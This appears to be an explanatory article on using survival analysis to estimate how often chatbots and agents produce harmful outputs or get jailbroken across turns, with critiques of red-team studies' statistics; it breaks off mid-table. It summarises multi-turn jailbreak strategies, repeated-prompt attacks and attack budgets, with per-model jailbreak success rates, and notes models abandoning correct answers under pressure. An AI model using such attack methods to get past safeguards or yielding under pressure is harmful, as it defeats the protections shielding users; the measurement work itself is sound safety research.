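# Estimating harmful-output rates in multi-turn AI sessions that end before a verdict

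## Sessions, verdicts and the basic survival quantities

Chatbots and AI agents run on large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from text how to respond to users. Developers add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, screening messages with filters, and setting rules for closing a chat or an account. These safeguards sometimes fail, and operators want to know how often.

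The evidence is a log of sessions. A session is one conversation or agent run, from first message to last, and consists of turns. A turn is one user message and the system's response. A person or an automatic classifier reads each response and gives a verdict of harmful or not harmful.

Counting goes wrong because sessions differ so much in length. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of 142,808 conversations from five chatbot platforms, has a mean of 4.62 turns per conversation and a median of only 2. For part of the same data, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports a mean of 11.2 exchanges and a median of 3 for conversations with Google's Gemini, compared with a mean of 1.6 and a median of 1 for Perplexity. A log like this contains very little evidence about tenth turns compared with first turns.

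The imbalance would not matter if the risk of failure were the same at every turn, but there is good reason to doubt that it is. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) similarly reports that three models under sustained attack mostly responded safely on the first turn, but did so less and less as the conversation went on. Because attackers are not ordinary users, this result is evidence of the trend's direction but hardly any evidence of its size in a live product.

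An operator therefore has to separate how likely a failure is at a given turn from how many sessions reach that turn. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, provides a way to do this. It developed from studies of patients and machine parts. *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, the 1958 paper by Kaplan and Meier behind the field's best-known method, mentions surgical patients who lose contact before they die, and vacuum tubes whose life test stops early because the tube breaks or somebody needs the test equipment. An unfinished chat is similar because the observer knows that nothing harmful happened up to some turn, but not what would have happened next.

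### How a session ends

The reason a session stops matters as much as the turn at which it stops. The usual endings are these:

- The system produces a harmful output.
- The user has what they came for.
- The user leaves without it, perhaps because a refusal made the session useless to them.
- A filter blocks the exchange.
- The operator bans the account.
- The model ends the chat. The AI developer Anthropic gave two of its models this ability in August 2025, as Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* (2025) describes. They may use it when repeated attempts to redirect an abusive user have failed, or when a user asks for it.
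- The connection drops, or a test runs out of turns, time or money.

Simulated sessions need explicit stopping rules, which also affect the data. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested a customer-support agent at the bank Nubank with artificial customers. In their main simulator, a conversation ended when the customer had reached the goal, when the goal proved unreachable, or at a limit on turns or tool use. In a simpler simulator built for comparison, it ended when the customer signalled completion, when the agent handed over to a human, or after ten customer messages. Only the simpler simulator had handover to a human as a stopping rule, so session lengths from the two are not strictly comparable even with the same agent.

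Of these endings, only a harmful output is the event, meaning the outcome whose timing the analysis studies. Specifically, the event is the first harmful output in a session. The conversation may continue after it, and later responses may be safe. *TAF-MED* (2026), which tested how LLMs respond to users who say they intend to treat themselves, ran 4,000 three-turn conversations. Of the 2,521 with an unsafe response at the second turn, 495 had a safe response at the third. A survival analysis still counts those 495 as failures, at the turn of their first unsafe response.

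Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, an introduction for cancer researchers, say a study must state what its event is and when observation starts and finishes. Analysts of chat logs have to define both themselves. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which trains models that handle both images and text to stay safe over many turns, scores every turn from −3 to 3 and counts anything below 2 as a failure. This threshold is strict, since a mildly positive score still fails. Analysts also need a rule for where a session begins and ends. After one of Anthropic's models has ended a chat, the user can open a new one immediately, or go back, edit an earlier message and continue along a new branch. The new chat is a new session, but the branch could count as either a new session or part of the old one, and the analyst has to choose before counting.

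Every other ending on the list leaves the event unobserved. Statisticians call this censoring, meaning that observation stops before the event and we know only that it had not yet occurred. Clark and colleagues list three ways censoring arises among patients, and each has a counterpart in AI sessions. The study may close while a patient is still well, as when a test reaches its turn limit. A patient may drop out of contact, as when a user leaves. Something else may happen to the patient that makes further follow-up impossible, as when a filter blocks the session or the operator bans the account. This last kind of ending is also called a competing event, because it makes the harmful output impossible in that session. Whether an analyst should treat it as censoring depends on the question being studied.

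### Hazard and survival

Write T for the turn at which a session produces its first harmful output. When turn t begins, some sessions are still running and have produced nothing harmful so far. These form the at-risk set. The hazard at turn t is the probability of the event at that turn among them:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The survival function is the probability that no harmful output has occurred by the end of turn t:

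S(t) = P(T > t)

To come through three turns, a session has to come through the first, then the second having survived the first, then the third having survived both. Each step has probability one minus the hazard, so the steps multiply:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, apply these definitions to LLMs. They tested nine models, kept the conversations in which the model's first answer was correct, and challenged that answer with up to eight follow-up prompts, some misleading, some emotional and some appealing to experts. Their event is the first answer that departs from the correct one, and they censor a conversation if the model is still correct after eight rounds. Inconsistency is a different failure from harm, but the same calculations apply to both.

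The hazard covers only conversations that have not yet failed, so it can differ widely from the share of all responses that are harmful at a given turn. In *TAF-MED*, 26.4% of responses were unsafe at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. By this measure the third turn looks nearly as dangerous as the second, but most of its unsafe responses came from conversations that had already failed.

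The hazard excludes those conversations. Of the 2,915 conversations with a safe first response, 1,565 failed at the second turn, a hazard of 53.7%. By the end 1,789 had failed, so 224 of the remaining 1,350 must have first failed at the third turn, a hazard of 16.6%. The first follow-up question produced most of these failures, and a model that withstood it was fairly likely to withstand the next one too.

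So a hazard need not rise as a conversation goes on. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) found that a large share of events came early in a very different task. Over 20 steps, an agent could either keep waiting for a larger reward or claim a smaller one and end the run. Across 84,540 runs, the paper reports an initial claim rate of 6.2%, compared with 17.6% over all 20 steps.

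A hazard also depends on which conversations are still going, so its causes are hard to identify. Li and colleagues found that sudden changes of subject between prompts raised the hazard of an inconsistent answer, while a large accumulated change over the conversation was associated with a lower hazard. They suggest that the models adapt. Another possibility is that conversations with a lot of accumulated change are mostly long ones, and that a conversation becomes long only if the model was robust on that question from the start.

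### Why turns are the unit of time

Much of survival analysis treats time as continuous. The hazard is then an instantaneous rate, and Clark and colleagues warn that there is no simple way to estimate it directly. Chats avoid this difficulty because a harmful output can occur only when the system responds. A user who leaves the keyboard for twenty minutes is not exposed to any during that time. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis*, a review of ways to turn survival problems into simpler prediction problems, calls discrete-time methods particularly useful where event times are discrete by nature, as turns clearly are.

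In discrete time the hazard is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. The data can be arranged in a table with one row for each person in each interval during which that person is at risk, and a column for whether the event happened. Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022) describe this layout for medical records in *Survival prediction models*. For a chat log, the table has one row per session and turn, up to the first harmful output or the end of the session. Any method that predicts a yes-or-no outcome can then estimate the hazard. Bogdanov and colleagues used logistic regression with a separate term for each of the 20 steps and further terms for the model and the experimental conditions, so they could estimate both the risk at each step and what raises it.

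Turns are an imperfect time scale because the exposure in each one can differ greatly. A chatbot turn may be a single sentence, while an agent may take dozens of actions before it responds. Comparing hazards between products therefore requires some care.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

Suppose that n sessions are at risk when a turn begins and that d of them produce their first harmful output in that turn. The natural estimate of the hazard is d/n. Putting these estimates into the formula for the survival function gives the Kaplan–Meier estimator:

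estimated S(t) = the product, over all turns up to t, of (1 − d/n)

*SaFeR-Steer* uses this formula for dialogues of up to ten turns. Each session counts in the denominator until it ends, so a session that ends after two turns still contributes two turns of evidence.

Kaplan and Meier explain the gain with a small example. A laboratory tests 100 items. In the first year 70 fail, and in the second year 15 more fail, so 15 survive both years. Meanwhile, the laboratory starts testing another 1,000 items, which it can watch for only one year. Of these, 750 fail and 250 are still working at the end of that year. The aim is to estimate the proportion of items that survive two years.

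One estimate uses only the first batch, in which 15 of 100 items survived, and ignores the second. A worse one drops the 250 items in the second batch that survived their first year, because nobody observed their second, but keeps the 750 that failed. That leaves 15 survivors among 850 items, or about one in 57, which Kaplan and Meier call absurd. An analyst makes the same mistake with chat logs by discarding every session that ended without a verdict on all its turns.

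Their own estimate treats each year separately. Both batches provide data on the first year, which 280 of 1,100 items survived (25.5%). Only the first batch provides data on the second year, which 15 of its 30 remaining items survived (50%). Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated 12.7% chance of surviving both years. The short observations make the first-year estimate more precise but don't affect the second-year estimate.

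When every session runs its full course, the product reduces to the proportion of survivors, so none of this is necessary. *TAF-MED* has verdicts for all 4,000 conversations at all three turns, so its overall failure rate, 71.6% of conversations with at least one unsafe response, comes from a simple count.

When failures and losses fall at the same time, Kaplan and Meier count the failures first. This convention matters more when time is measured in turns rather than days or weeks, because many sessions in a chat log end on the same turn. It suits chat logs well, since the user decides whether to continue only after the system has given a response, harmful or not.

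### A thousand sessions

The following example uses invented counts that are small enough to check by hand. An operator logs 1,000 sessions of at most three turns each. Blocks and departures take effect after the verdict on that turn's response.

| Turn | At risk | Harmful | Blocked | User leaves | Reach the limit unharmed | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 40 | 450 | – | 1% | 99.0% |
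| 2 | 500 | 10 | 40 | 250 | – | 2% | 97.0% |
| 3 | 200 | 10 | 20 | – | 170 | 5% | 92.2% |

Each row of the at-risk column is calculated from the row above. Of the 1,000 sessions at the first turn, 10 become harmful, a filter blocks 40 and 450 users leave, so 500 sessions begin the second turn. The same subtraction leaves 200 for the third. The hazards at the three turns are 10/1,000, 10/500 and 10/200.

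The most obvious summary is the pooled rate, which is the number of harmful outputs divided by the number of turns: 30/1,700, or 1.8% per turn. This rate doesn't show that the hazard rises fivefold between the first turn and the third. The number of harmful outputs is the same in every row, so the hazard rises only because the at-risk set shrinks.

The pooled rate is an average of the three hazards in which each counts in proportion to the sessions at risk. The first turn supplies 59% of the weight and the third only 12%. An analyst who took 1.8% as the risk of every turn would put the risk of a three-turn session at 5.2%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, censoring both the users who leave and the sessions that a filter blocks, is

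1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 7.8%

which is half as high again. A pooled rate also moves when users change their habits and the safeguards stay exactly as they were. With the same three hazards but no departures or blocks, it would come to 2.6%, simply because more sessions would reach the risky third turn.

Rates per response are still the right measure for some purposes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off conversations from an existing product at a certain point and have an unreleased model write the next response, to estimate how common misbehaviour would be after release. In one application, OpenAI regenerated the final response in about 100,000 conversations, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in about 0.003% of responses. A developer can use this method to estimate how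 often bad responses would occur in traffic with the same mix of short and long conversations, but needs the hazards to calculate the chance that a three-turn session contains a bad response.

The 7.8% estimate is less precise than one might expect from 1,000 sessions. Kaplan and Meier's formula for the variance of their estimate multiplies S(t)² by the sum of d/(n(n − d)) over the turns. For the table, it gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points and so a 95% interval of roughly 4.6% to 11.0%. The third turn, with its 200 sessions, accounts for more than four fifths of the variance. The estimate is about as precise as one from 270 sessions that all ran to the limit, a number Kaplan and Meier call the effective sample size. The table contains no information about a fourth turn, so survival after that turn could be anywhere from zero to 92.2%.

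Kaplan–Meier relies on the assumption that sessions that stopped would have faced the same hazards, had they continued, as the sessions that did continue. This assumption is a bigger concern than sampling error. Clark and colleagues state it for patients, saying that those who drop out at a given time must be as likely to have a later event as those who remain.

Suppose all 1,000 sessions ran for three turns at the estimated hazards. Ten would fail at the first turn, 2% of the remaining 990 (about 20) at the second, and 5% of the remaining 970 (about 49) at the third. The total would be about 78 failures, but the log contains only 30. The other 48 are projected for sessions that had already stopped, and the only evidence for them comes from the sessions that continued.

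Clark and colleagues add that few losses are likely to cause little bias. In the table, however, 490 of 1,000 sessions stop without a harmful output at the first turn, so the operator cannot assume that the bias is small. Users who leave may run a different risk from users who stay, and a filter that works at all blocks sessions that differ from the rest. The turn and type of each ending cannot show whether losses are independent of failures. Kaplan and Meier point out that a model in which the two are independent can always reproduce such a record, and so can many models in which they are dependent.

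## Red-team tests that stop at a fixed number of attempts

The Kaplan–Meier estimate relies on the assumption that stopped sessions face the same hazards as continuing ones. Nobody can confirm this from a log of ordinary chats, but a tester can make it true by deciding in advance when every session will stop. Many red-team tests, in which people or programs attack a system to find its failures, work this way. The tester allows, say, ten attempts at a jailbreak, meaning a response that the model's safeguards should have prevented. If all ten fail, the tester records the case as censored at ten.

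Stopping a red-team test at a fixed number of attempts is administrative censoring, which means censoring at a limit fixed in advance. Kvamme and Borgan (2019) explain in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* that this kind of censoring is distinctive because the analyst knows when observation of every subject would have ended, including subjects who had the event first. In their example, they follow customers of a music-streaming service until 29 January 2017, so observation of a customer who cancelled in 2016 would have ended on that day if the customer had stayed.

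A fixed limit on attempts does not bias the estimate, because the limit does not depend on what happens in the session. If the limit is ten, testing stops there whether the model would have failed on the eleventh attempt or held out for a thousand. Up to the limit, the at-risk set therefore contains every case that has not yet failed. If all cases share one limit, the Kaplan–Meier estimate again reduces to the share of cases that have not yet failed.

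A limit that depends on the case does not give this protection. A tester who allows twenty attempts on prompts that look difficult and five on the rest will estimate the hazards after the fifth attempt from difficult prompts alone. Giving up early on prompts that seem hopeless causes a similar problem that is harder to notice.

### What the studies count as time

Li and colleagues and Bogdanov and colleagues both used fixed limits, but the event they measured was not a harmful output. Two other studies count jailbreaks. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents would carry out harmful tasks. Their automated attacker tried up to ten strategies on each of 176 prompts, with up to ten turns per strategy, and stopped at the first strategy that completed the whole task. In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*,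 Topol (2026) sent each of 60 prompts, with the wording unchanged, up to ten times to each of three small models, stopping when a response gave at least partial help with the harmful request.

| Study | Unit of time | Limit | Event | Unbroken at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Challenge to a correct answer | 8 | Wrong answer | 37% of test conversations |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Decision to wait or claim a reward | 20 | Early claim | 82.4% of runs |
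| Talokar and colleagues | Attack strategy | 10 | Completed harmful task | 15% to 71% of prompts, depending on the model |
| Topol | Repeat of one prompt | 10 | Partial or full compliance | 48% to 93% of prompts, depending on the model |

In both jailbreak studies, the survival function gives the chance that a prompt is still unbroken after a given number of attempts, not the chance that a conversation is still harmless after a given number of turns. Talokar and colleagues cap each strategy at ten turns and count a strategy that runs out of turns as failed rather than censored, so a cap of twenty turns would probably have raised the hazard of every strategy.

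### Discovery curves and single-number summaries

Talokar and colleagues plot the survival function upside down. Their discovery function is the probability that the attacker has found a jailbreak by strategy s:

Dis(s) = 1 − S(s)

The restricted mean jailbreak discovery summarizes a whole curve by adding up the share of prompts broken so far after each of the ten strategies. Suppose two models both break on half of the prompts by the tenth strategy. The total is 10 × 0.5 = 5 if every jailbreak comes from the first strategy, but only 0.5 if they all come from the tenth. The measure can therefore separate models that have the same overall success rate, but it grows with the number of strategies allowed, so it can compare only tests that stop at the same point.

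The table below gives their results in English. The first three columns of figures show the average AgentHarm score, which measures from 0 to 100 how much of the harmful task the agent completed. The last column shows the discovery function at ten strategies, averaged over prompts that named the tools to use and prompts that did not.

| Model | Single prompt | Up to 5 strategies | Up to 10 strategies | Prompts broken within 10 |
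|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 29% |

Doubling the limit from five strategies to ten added only three to five points for every model. The ranking also changes with the number of attempts. Gemini 3 Flash did worst with a single prompt, but Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse than it with several strategies. All five models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The rates are also less precise than they would be with 176 unrelated prompts, because the prompts are four wordings each of 44 harmful behaviours, and a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the others. The confidence intervals for the discovery curves are calculated as if all 176 prompts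 were independent.

Topol reports a survival of 0.90 after ten tries for Llama 3.2, 0.48 for Phi-3 Mini and 0.93 for Qwen3, all models with three to four billion parameters. Of the 60 prompts, 6, 31 and 4 broke, respectively. Phi-3 Mini is clearly the weakest of the three, but the difference between six failures and four is too small to rank the other two. A log-rank test, which compares whole survival curves, finds no significant difference between Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.

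The same results give Llama 3.2 a median time to jailbreak of 2 tries. A survival median is the first try by which half of the prompts have produced a jailbreak, but 90% never did for this model, so the figure can only be the median among the six that did. Phi-3 Mini's median is also given as 2, although its survival is still 0.57 after five tries, so its true median lies between the sixth and tenth tries. Taking the median over successful jailbreaks alone discards the censored cases and makes a robust model look as easy to jailbreak as a weak one.

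Bogdanov and colleagues' summary has a similar problem. They report a median of 17 steps among the runs that failed, and a restricted mean survival time (the average number of steps an agent waited, up to the limit of 20) of 16.47. But the 82.4% of runs that reached the limit already contribute 0.824 × 20 = 16.48 steps to that mean. A median of 17 implies that at least half of the failing runs lasted until step 17, which would add about 1.4 more. The two figures cannot both be right, and the mean appears to count every failing run as zero steps.

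Topol also calls the censoring in his test "informative", because a model that resists ten tries has shown some robustness. In statistics, however, censoring is informative when its timing is related to the risk that would have followed. A limit of ten tries for every prompt is non-informative by that definition, and Topol himself assumes non-informative censoring when he discusses the limitations of his work.

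### Models of what raises the risk

Survival curves compare groups. To estimate how a feature of the conversation changes the risk, researchers usually turn to the Cox proportional hazards model:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, which can take any shape over time, and x is the feature. A given change in the feature multiplies the hazard by the same factor, called the hazard ratio, at every turn. With baseline hazards of 1%, 2% and 5%, as in the table of 1,000 sessions, a hazard ratio of 2 would give 2%, 4% and 10%.

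Talokar and colleagues use a Cox model to test whether agents are easier to jailbreak in languages other than English. Each harmful task has its own baseline hazard, so the model compares languages within the same task and differences in task difficulty don't distort the comparison. Across three models and six languages, 5 of the 18 confidence intervals exclude a hazard ratio of 1. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to jailbreak in French, Ukrainian and Urdu. Qwen3-Next was harder to jailbreak in Hindi and Telugu, apparently because it used the tools less well in those languages and failed to complete the task. GPT-5.1 showed no clear difference. About one interval in 18 would exclude 1 by chance, so some of these differences are probably real, but their direction varies by model.

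An accelerated-failure-time (AFT) model puts the effect on time instead of on the hazard:

log T = μ + σε

The features determine μ, and ε is random variation. If a feature has an acceleration factor of 2, all survival times double, so a median of four turns becomes eight. In the Weibull version, the survival function is exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), and the hazard rises over time when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1. The model is simple, but the analyst has to choose the form of ε's distribution in advance. The model also treats time as continuous, which is a rough approximation for eight turns.

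Li and colleagues used their 36,951 turns to fit both kinds of model and a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees. They held back a fifth of the conversations as a test set and judged the predictions in two ways.

The C-index measures how well a model ranks conversations by risk. Among pairs where the analyst knows which conversation failed first, it is the share in which the model assigned the higher risk to the one that failed first. Random guessing scores 0.5. The best AFT models reached 0.874, the Cox models 0.861 and 0.868, and the forest 0.845, so all of them ranked conversations about equally well.

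The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of survival and the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for failure), so lower is better. Averaged over the eight turns, the AFT models scored about 0.18 and the Cox models about 0.34. Li and colleagues attribute the Cox models' worse scores to the assumption of proportional hazards, which failed its check for one of their main features, the change between one user prompt and the next (p = 0.032 in the simpler Cox model and 0.021 in the larger one). The effect of such a change depends on the turn when it occurs, but a single hazard ratio averages the effect over all turns.

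That explanation seems incomplete. A forecast of 50% for every conversation scores 0.25, and the Cox models did worse than this from the third turn on. Even a Kaplan–Meier curve, which ignores every feature, should have scored about 0.25 at worst.

The scoring may be part of the problem. One AFT model's score fell from 0.116 at the seventh turn to 0.000 at the eighth, which would mean perfect prediction. Kvamme and Borgan describe a flaw in the usual Brier score for censored data that can produce such a number. The score counts a conversation at turn t only if the analyst saw it fail by then or continue past t. No conversation continues past the eighth turn, so only failures count there, and a model that predicts certain failure for every conversation gets a perfect score. Of the 140 test conversations in Li and colleagues' table of alerts, 52 survived, so that prediction should score 0.37.

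Kvamme and Borgan's remedy is easy to apply when every conversation has the same turn limit. The analyst knows whether each conversation had failed by the eighth turn, so the ordinary score works without weights. Excluding the eighth turn, the averages are 0.20 for the Weibull model and 0.33 for the simpler Cox model, so the flaw at that turn would explain only part of the gap.

Li and colleagues also turned an AFT model into an early-warning system. It raised an alert before the failure in 76% of the 88 test conversations that failed, and it raised one in 19% of the 52 that survived. They treat the alerts in surviving conversations as false alarms, but some of those conversations might have failed at a ninth challenge. The size of the test set is also puzzling, because it has 140 conversations and a fifth of a corpus with 36,951 turns should contain about 800.

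### How the limit changes the success rate

Jailbreak studies usually report an attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests on which the attack eventually works. This rate is the discovery function at whatever attempt limit the study used.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested five published multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests under two budgets. The larger budget kept each attack's original settings and allowed up to 50 interactions with the target model. The smaller one allowed at most 10 interactions, with three retries per turn and no restarts. Against GPT-5, the success rate of an attack called CoA fell from 81.1% with the larger budget to 45.9% with the smaller one. ActorBreaker's rate fell from 35.2% to 15.1%, while Crescendo's barely changed, from 24.1% to 24.8%. ActorBreaker therefore went from 11 percentage points above Crescendo to almost 10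 points below it.

Apart from chance, shortening the limit on an otherwise identical attack can only lower its success rate, and both rates would lie on the same discovery curve. Zhang and colleagues also changed the rules on retries and restarts, and Crescendo's success rate against GPT-4o rose by five points under the tighter settings. Some of the differences therefore come from the other rules or from chance.

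Rankings can also reverse when only the number of tries changes. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The attack with the lower success rate on a single try had the higher rate by the fifteenth. Success rates from different studies are therefore not comparable when the studies don't report how many tries they allowed.

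### Why a pooled hazard falls

In most of these tests, the hazard is highest at the start. A mix of easy and hard cases produces this pattern too, so it doesn't by itself show that a model becomes safer after withstanding the first attempts.

In a hypothetical set of 100 prompts, half have a 40% chance of breaking on each try, and the other half never break. Each prompt's hazard stays the same across tries.

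| Try | Still unbroken | Breakable prompts among them | Expected to break | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 80 | 30 | 12 | 15% |
| 3 | 68 | 18 | 7.2 | 10.6% |

By the tenth attempt, the pooled hazard has fallen to 0.4%. Breakable prompts leave the at-risk set as they break, so prompts that cannot break make up a growing share of it. With any mixture of constant hazards, the pooled hazard can fall or stay level but never rise.

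There is good evidence that jailbreak data contain such mixtures. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) analysed repeated attacks on 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, the chance that all attempts fail shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as it must when attempts are independent and the hazard is constant. Averaged over prompts, it shrank far more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of attempts. The paper attributes this difference to a small group of prompts with very low success rates. Llama 3 8B, which was jailbroken on every prompt within the attempt limit, had no such group and did not follow the power law.

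Feng and colleagues use this to predict what happens beyond the limit. They assume that the success rates of the prompts follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Under that assumption the pooled hazard at try t is

h(t) = α / (α + β + t − 1)

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that they use in a simulation, it falls from 9.1% at the first try to 3.0% at the tenth and 0.4% at the hundredth. Their preferred estimator takes the share of prompts still unbroken after n tries and scales it up to N:

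unbroken after N = unbroken after n × (n/N)^α

If half of the prompts withstand 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 20% should withstand 1,000. An analyst who assumed the same hazard for every prompt would predict 0.1%. In the paper's tests, predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

However, the prediction depends on the most resistant prompts, which had not yet produced a harmful output when the test stopped. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates under repeated sampling do not follow a clean power law. Feng and colleagues themselves warn that α and β describe one set of prompts under one attack and may change with either. A test with a fixed limit gives a trustworthy estimate up to that limit, but any estimate beyond it comes from the assumed distribution.

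### "Infant mortality" and "protective" drift

Topol finds that Phi-3 Mini's hazard falls over the ten tries. He calls this pattern "infant mortality", an engineering term for devices that tend to fail early or not at all. He also describes the first six tries as a window in which the model's guardrails weaken, and suggests resetting the context as a defence.

Whether this makes sense depends on what was in the model's context at the second try. Topol's protocol begins with a fresh conversation and ends with an instruction to repeat up to ten times. He doesn't say outright whether each repeat starts from the first step, but that is the natural reading, and he describes the attacks as single-turn. If so, the model has no memory of earlier tries, and each prompt has a constant hazard by design. Nothing can weaken between tries, and there is no context to reset. The only possible reasons for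 the fall are then mixed difficulty and chance.

The data fit this well. Of the 60 prompts tried on Phi-3 Mini, 26 got past the guardrails in the first five tries, and only 5 of the remaining 34 did in the next five. The prompts differ in difficulty, since 80% of those about misinformation succeeded within ten tries but only 25% of those about illegal activities did. If the repeats shared a conversation, the guardrails could in principle have changed, but the pooled curve still couldn't show it.

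The tester could settle whether the repeats are independent by sending every prompt ten times, even after a jailbreak. The share of harmful responses at each try would stay level if the repeats were independent and shift if the model were changing. Stopping at the first jailbreak saves computing time but makes this comparison impossible.

Topol also recommends models with a low, steady hazard for long-running applications. His data cannot support this advice, because ten separate one-turn conversations provide no evidence about the tenth turn of a single conversation.

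In Bogdanov and colleagues' data, the pooled hazard drops from 6.2% at the first step to an average of about 0.7% over the other 19. This pool, too, is clearly a mixture. Each of the eight models faced the same 64 experimental conditions, yet the number of classifiable failures ranged from 15 for GPT-4o-mini to 4,545 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Telling an agent to act as a child multiplied the odds of failure by 8.65, compared with telling it to act as an adult.

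The curves for individual models are more informative than the pooled curve. Some are nearly flat and others have an early spike, but Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small have a second period of raised hazard late in the run. A mixture of constant hazards cannot produce a late rise, so something must have changed as those runs went on. One possible cause is that the agent could see which step it had reached. Bogdanov and colleagues' regression adjusts for differences between models, but it assumes the same pattern over time for every model on the log-odds scale, which is inconsistent with their own curves.

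Mixed difficulty is also relevant to Li and colleagues' finding that accumulated drift, the total change in meaning across the user's prompts, was associated with a lower hazard. They call this drift "genuinely protective". The follow-ups came from eight fixed templates, such as asking whether the model is sure or claiming that most people disagree, so drift in this test is more a change of wording and pressure than of topic.

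Selection could produce the same result even if the models never adapt. Suppose there are two groups of 100 conversations, each half fragile and half solid, and solid ones never fail. In the first group, an abrupt opening challenge breaks 60% of the fragile conversations, leaving 70 conversations, of which 20 are fragile. In the second, a mild challenge breaks 20% of them, leaving 90, of which 40 are fragile. Both groups then face an identical challenge that breaks 40% of the remaining fragile conversations. The hazard is 8/70 = 11.4% in the first group, which has more accumulated drift, and 16/90 = 17.8% in the second. Earlier drift looks protective only because it removed more of the fragile conversations before the second challenge.

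Li and colleagues answer that the result also holds in their AFT models, where accumulated drift multiplies survival times by 1.4 to 2.6. But those models summarize drift over each conversation as a whole, so they can't confirm that drift protects a conversation still in progress. If the summary stops at the failure, a long conversation has more drift simply because it had more prompts. If it covers all eight prompts, it includes some that came after the failure.

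Elsewhere, the same study classes the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated drift as high-risk. Their median survival was 4.2 turns, against at least 7.8 for the low-risk group, which is hard to reconcile with drift being protective. Adaptation is still possible, but a convincing test would compare different orders of challenges on the same question and model, with a separate baseline for each question-model pair, much as Talokar and colleagues do for harmful tasks.

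### What fixed limits leave out

Even a perfectly run test of this kind measures how often a safeguard would fail within ten attempts if the attacker always kept trying until one succeeded or all ten were used. An automated attacker does this, but a person who gets a refusal may give up, rephrase the request or open another chatbot, and an operator's filter may end the session before the second attempt.

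Red-team tests also start from requests selected as harmful, so their hazards cannot be applied directly to traffic in which such requests are rare. An operator could correct for this by estimating how common such requests are, but would still need to know how long the people who make them stay in a session.

Nobody fixes session length in live use. An operator can cap conversations at ten turns, or stop some at random to learn more, but a cap censors only the sessions that reach it. In the table of 1,000 sessions, the three-turn limit accounts for 170 endings, compared with 800 for departures and blocks.

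## What departures and blocks do to the rate being estimated

Of the 1,000 sessions in the worked table, 700 ended when the user left and 100 ended when a filter blocked them. Once a user has left, the system produces nothing more in that session, so the operator knows that no harm occurs later in it. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 7.8% nevertheless treats all 800 sessions as censored, as if they had continued unobserved.

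Some sessions continue after their logs stop, for example because logging fails, the operator stores only the first few turns, or the user moves the conversation to an app that keeps no records. In a table of session lengths, these sessions look like departures, so the operator needs to record why each log stops.

Counting different kinds of endings as one event can hide patterns that a model would otherwise find. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, Gurov (2026) followed 32.5 million lines of code in 120 software projects. He first counted every deletion as the same event, and his models ranked the lines within a project barely better than chance (a C-index of 0.54). He then separated lines that disappeared with a whole file or in a bulk edit from lines that somebody revised in a small edit. For the small revisions, the C-index was 0.71. He advises tabulating how things end before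 fitting any model.

### When an ending counts as censoring

*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) defines a censoring event as one that leaves the later outcomes of interest unknown. Whether a departure or a block is censoring therefore depends on the question. Neither is censoring if an operator asks how many sessions turned harmful, because the answer for the ended session is known, but both are if the operator asks what would have happened had the session continued, because that outcome is unknown.

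By this definition, even the three-turn limit does not count as censoring if the question is only about three turns, because the operator saw all three turns of the 170 sessions that reached the limit.

An analyst therefore has to choose an estimand, the exact quantity to be estimated, before deciding how to code the endings. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) makes a similar point about clinical trials, that competing events are part of the question and it is wrong to speak of adjusting for them.

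### Four rates from one table

| Question about sessions of up to three turns | Answer |
|---|---|
| What share turn harmful as things are? | 3.0% |
| What share would if no user left but the filter stayed on? | 7.2% |
| What share would if no user left and the filter were off? | 7.8% or 8.6% |

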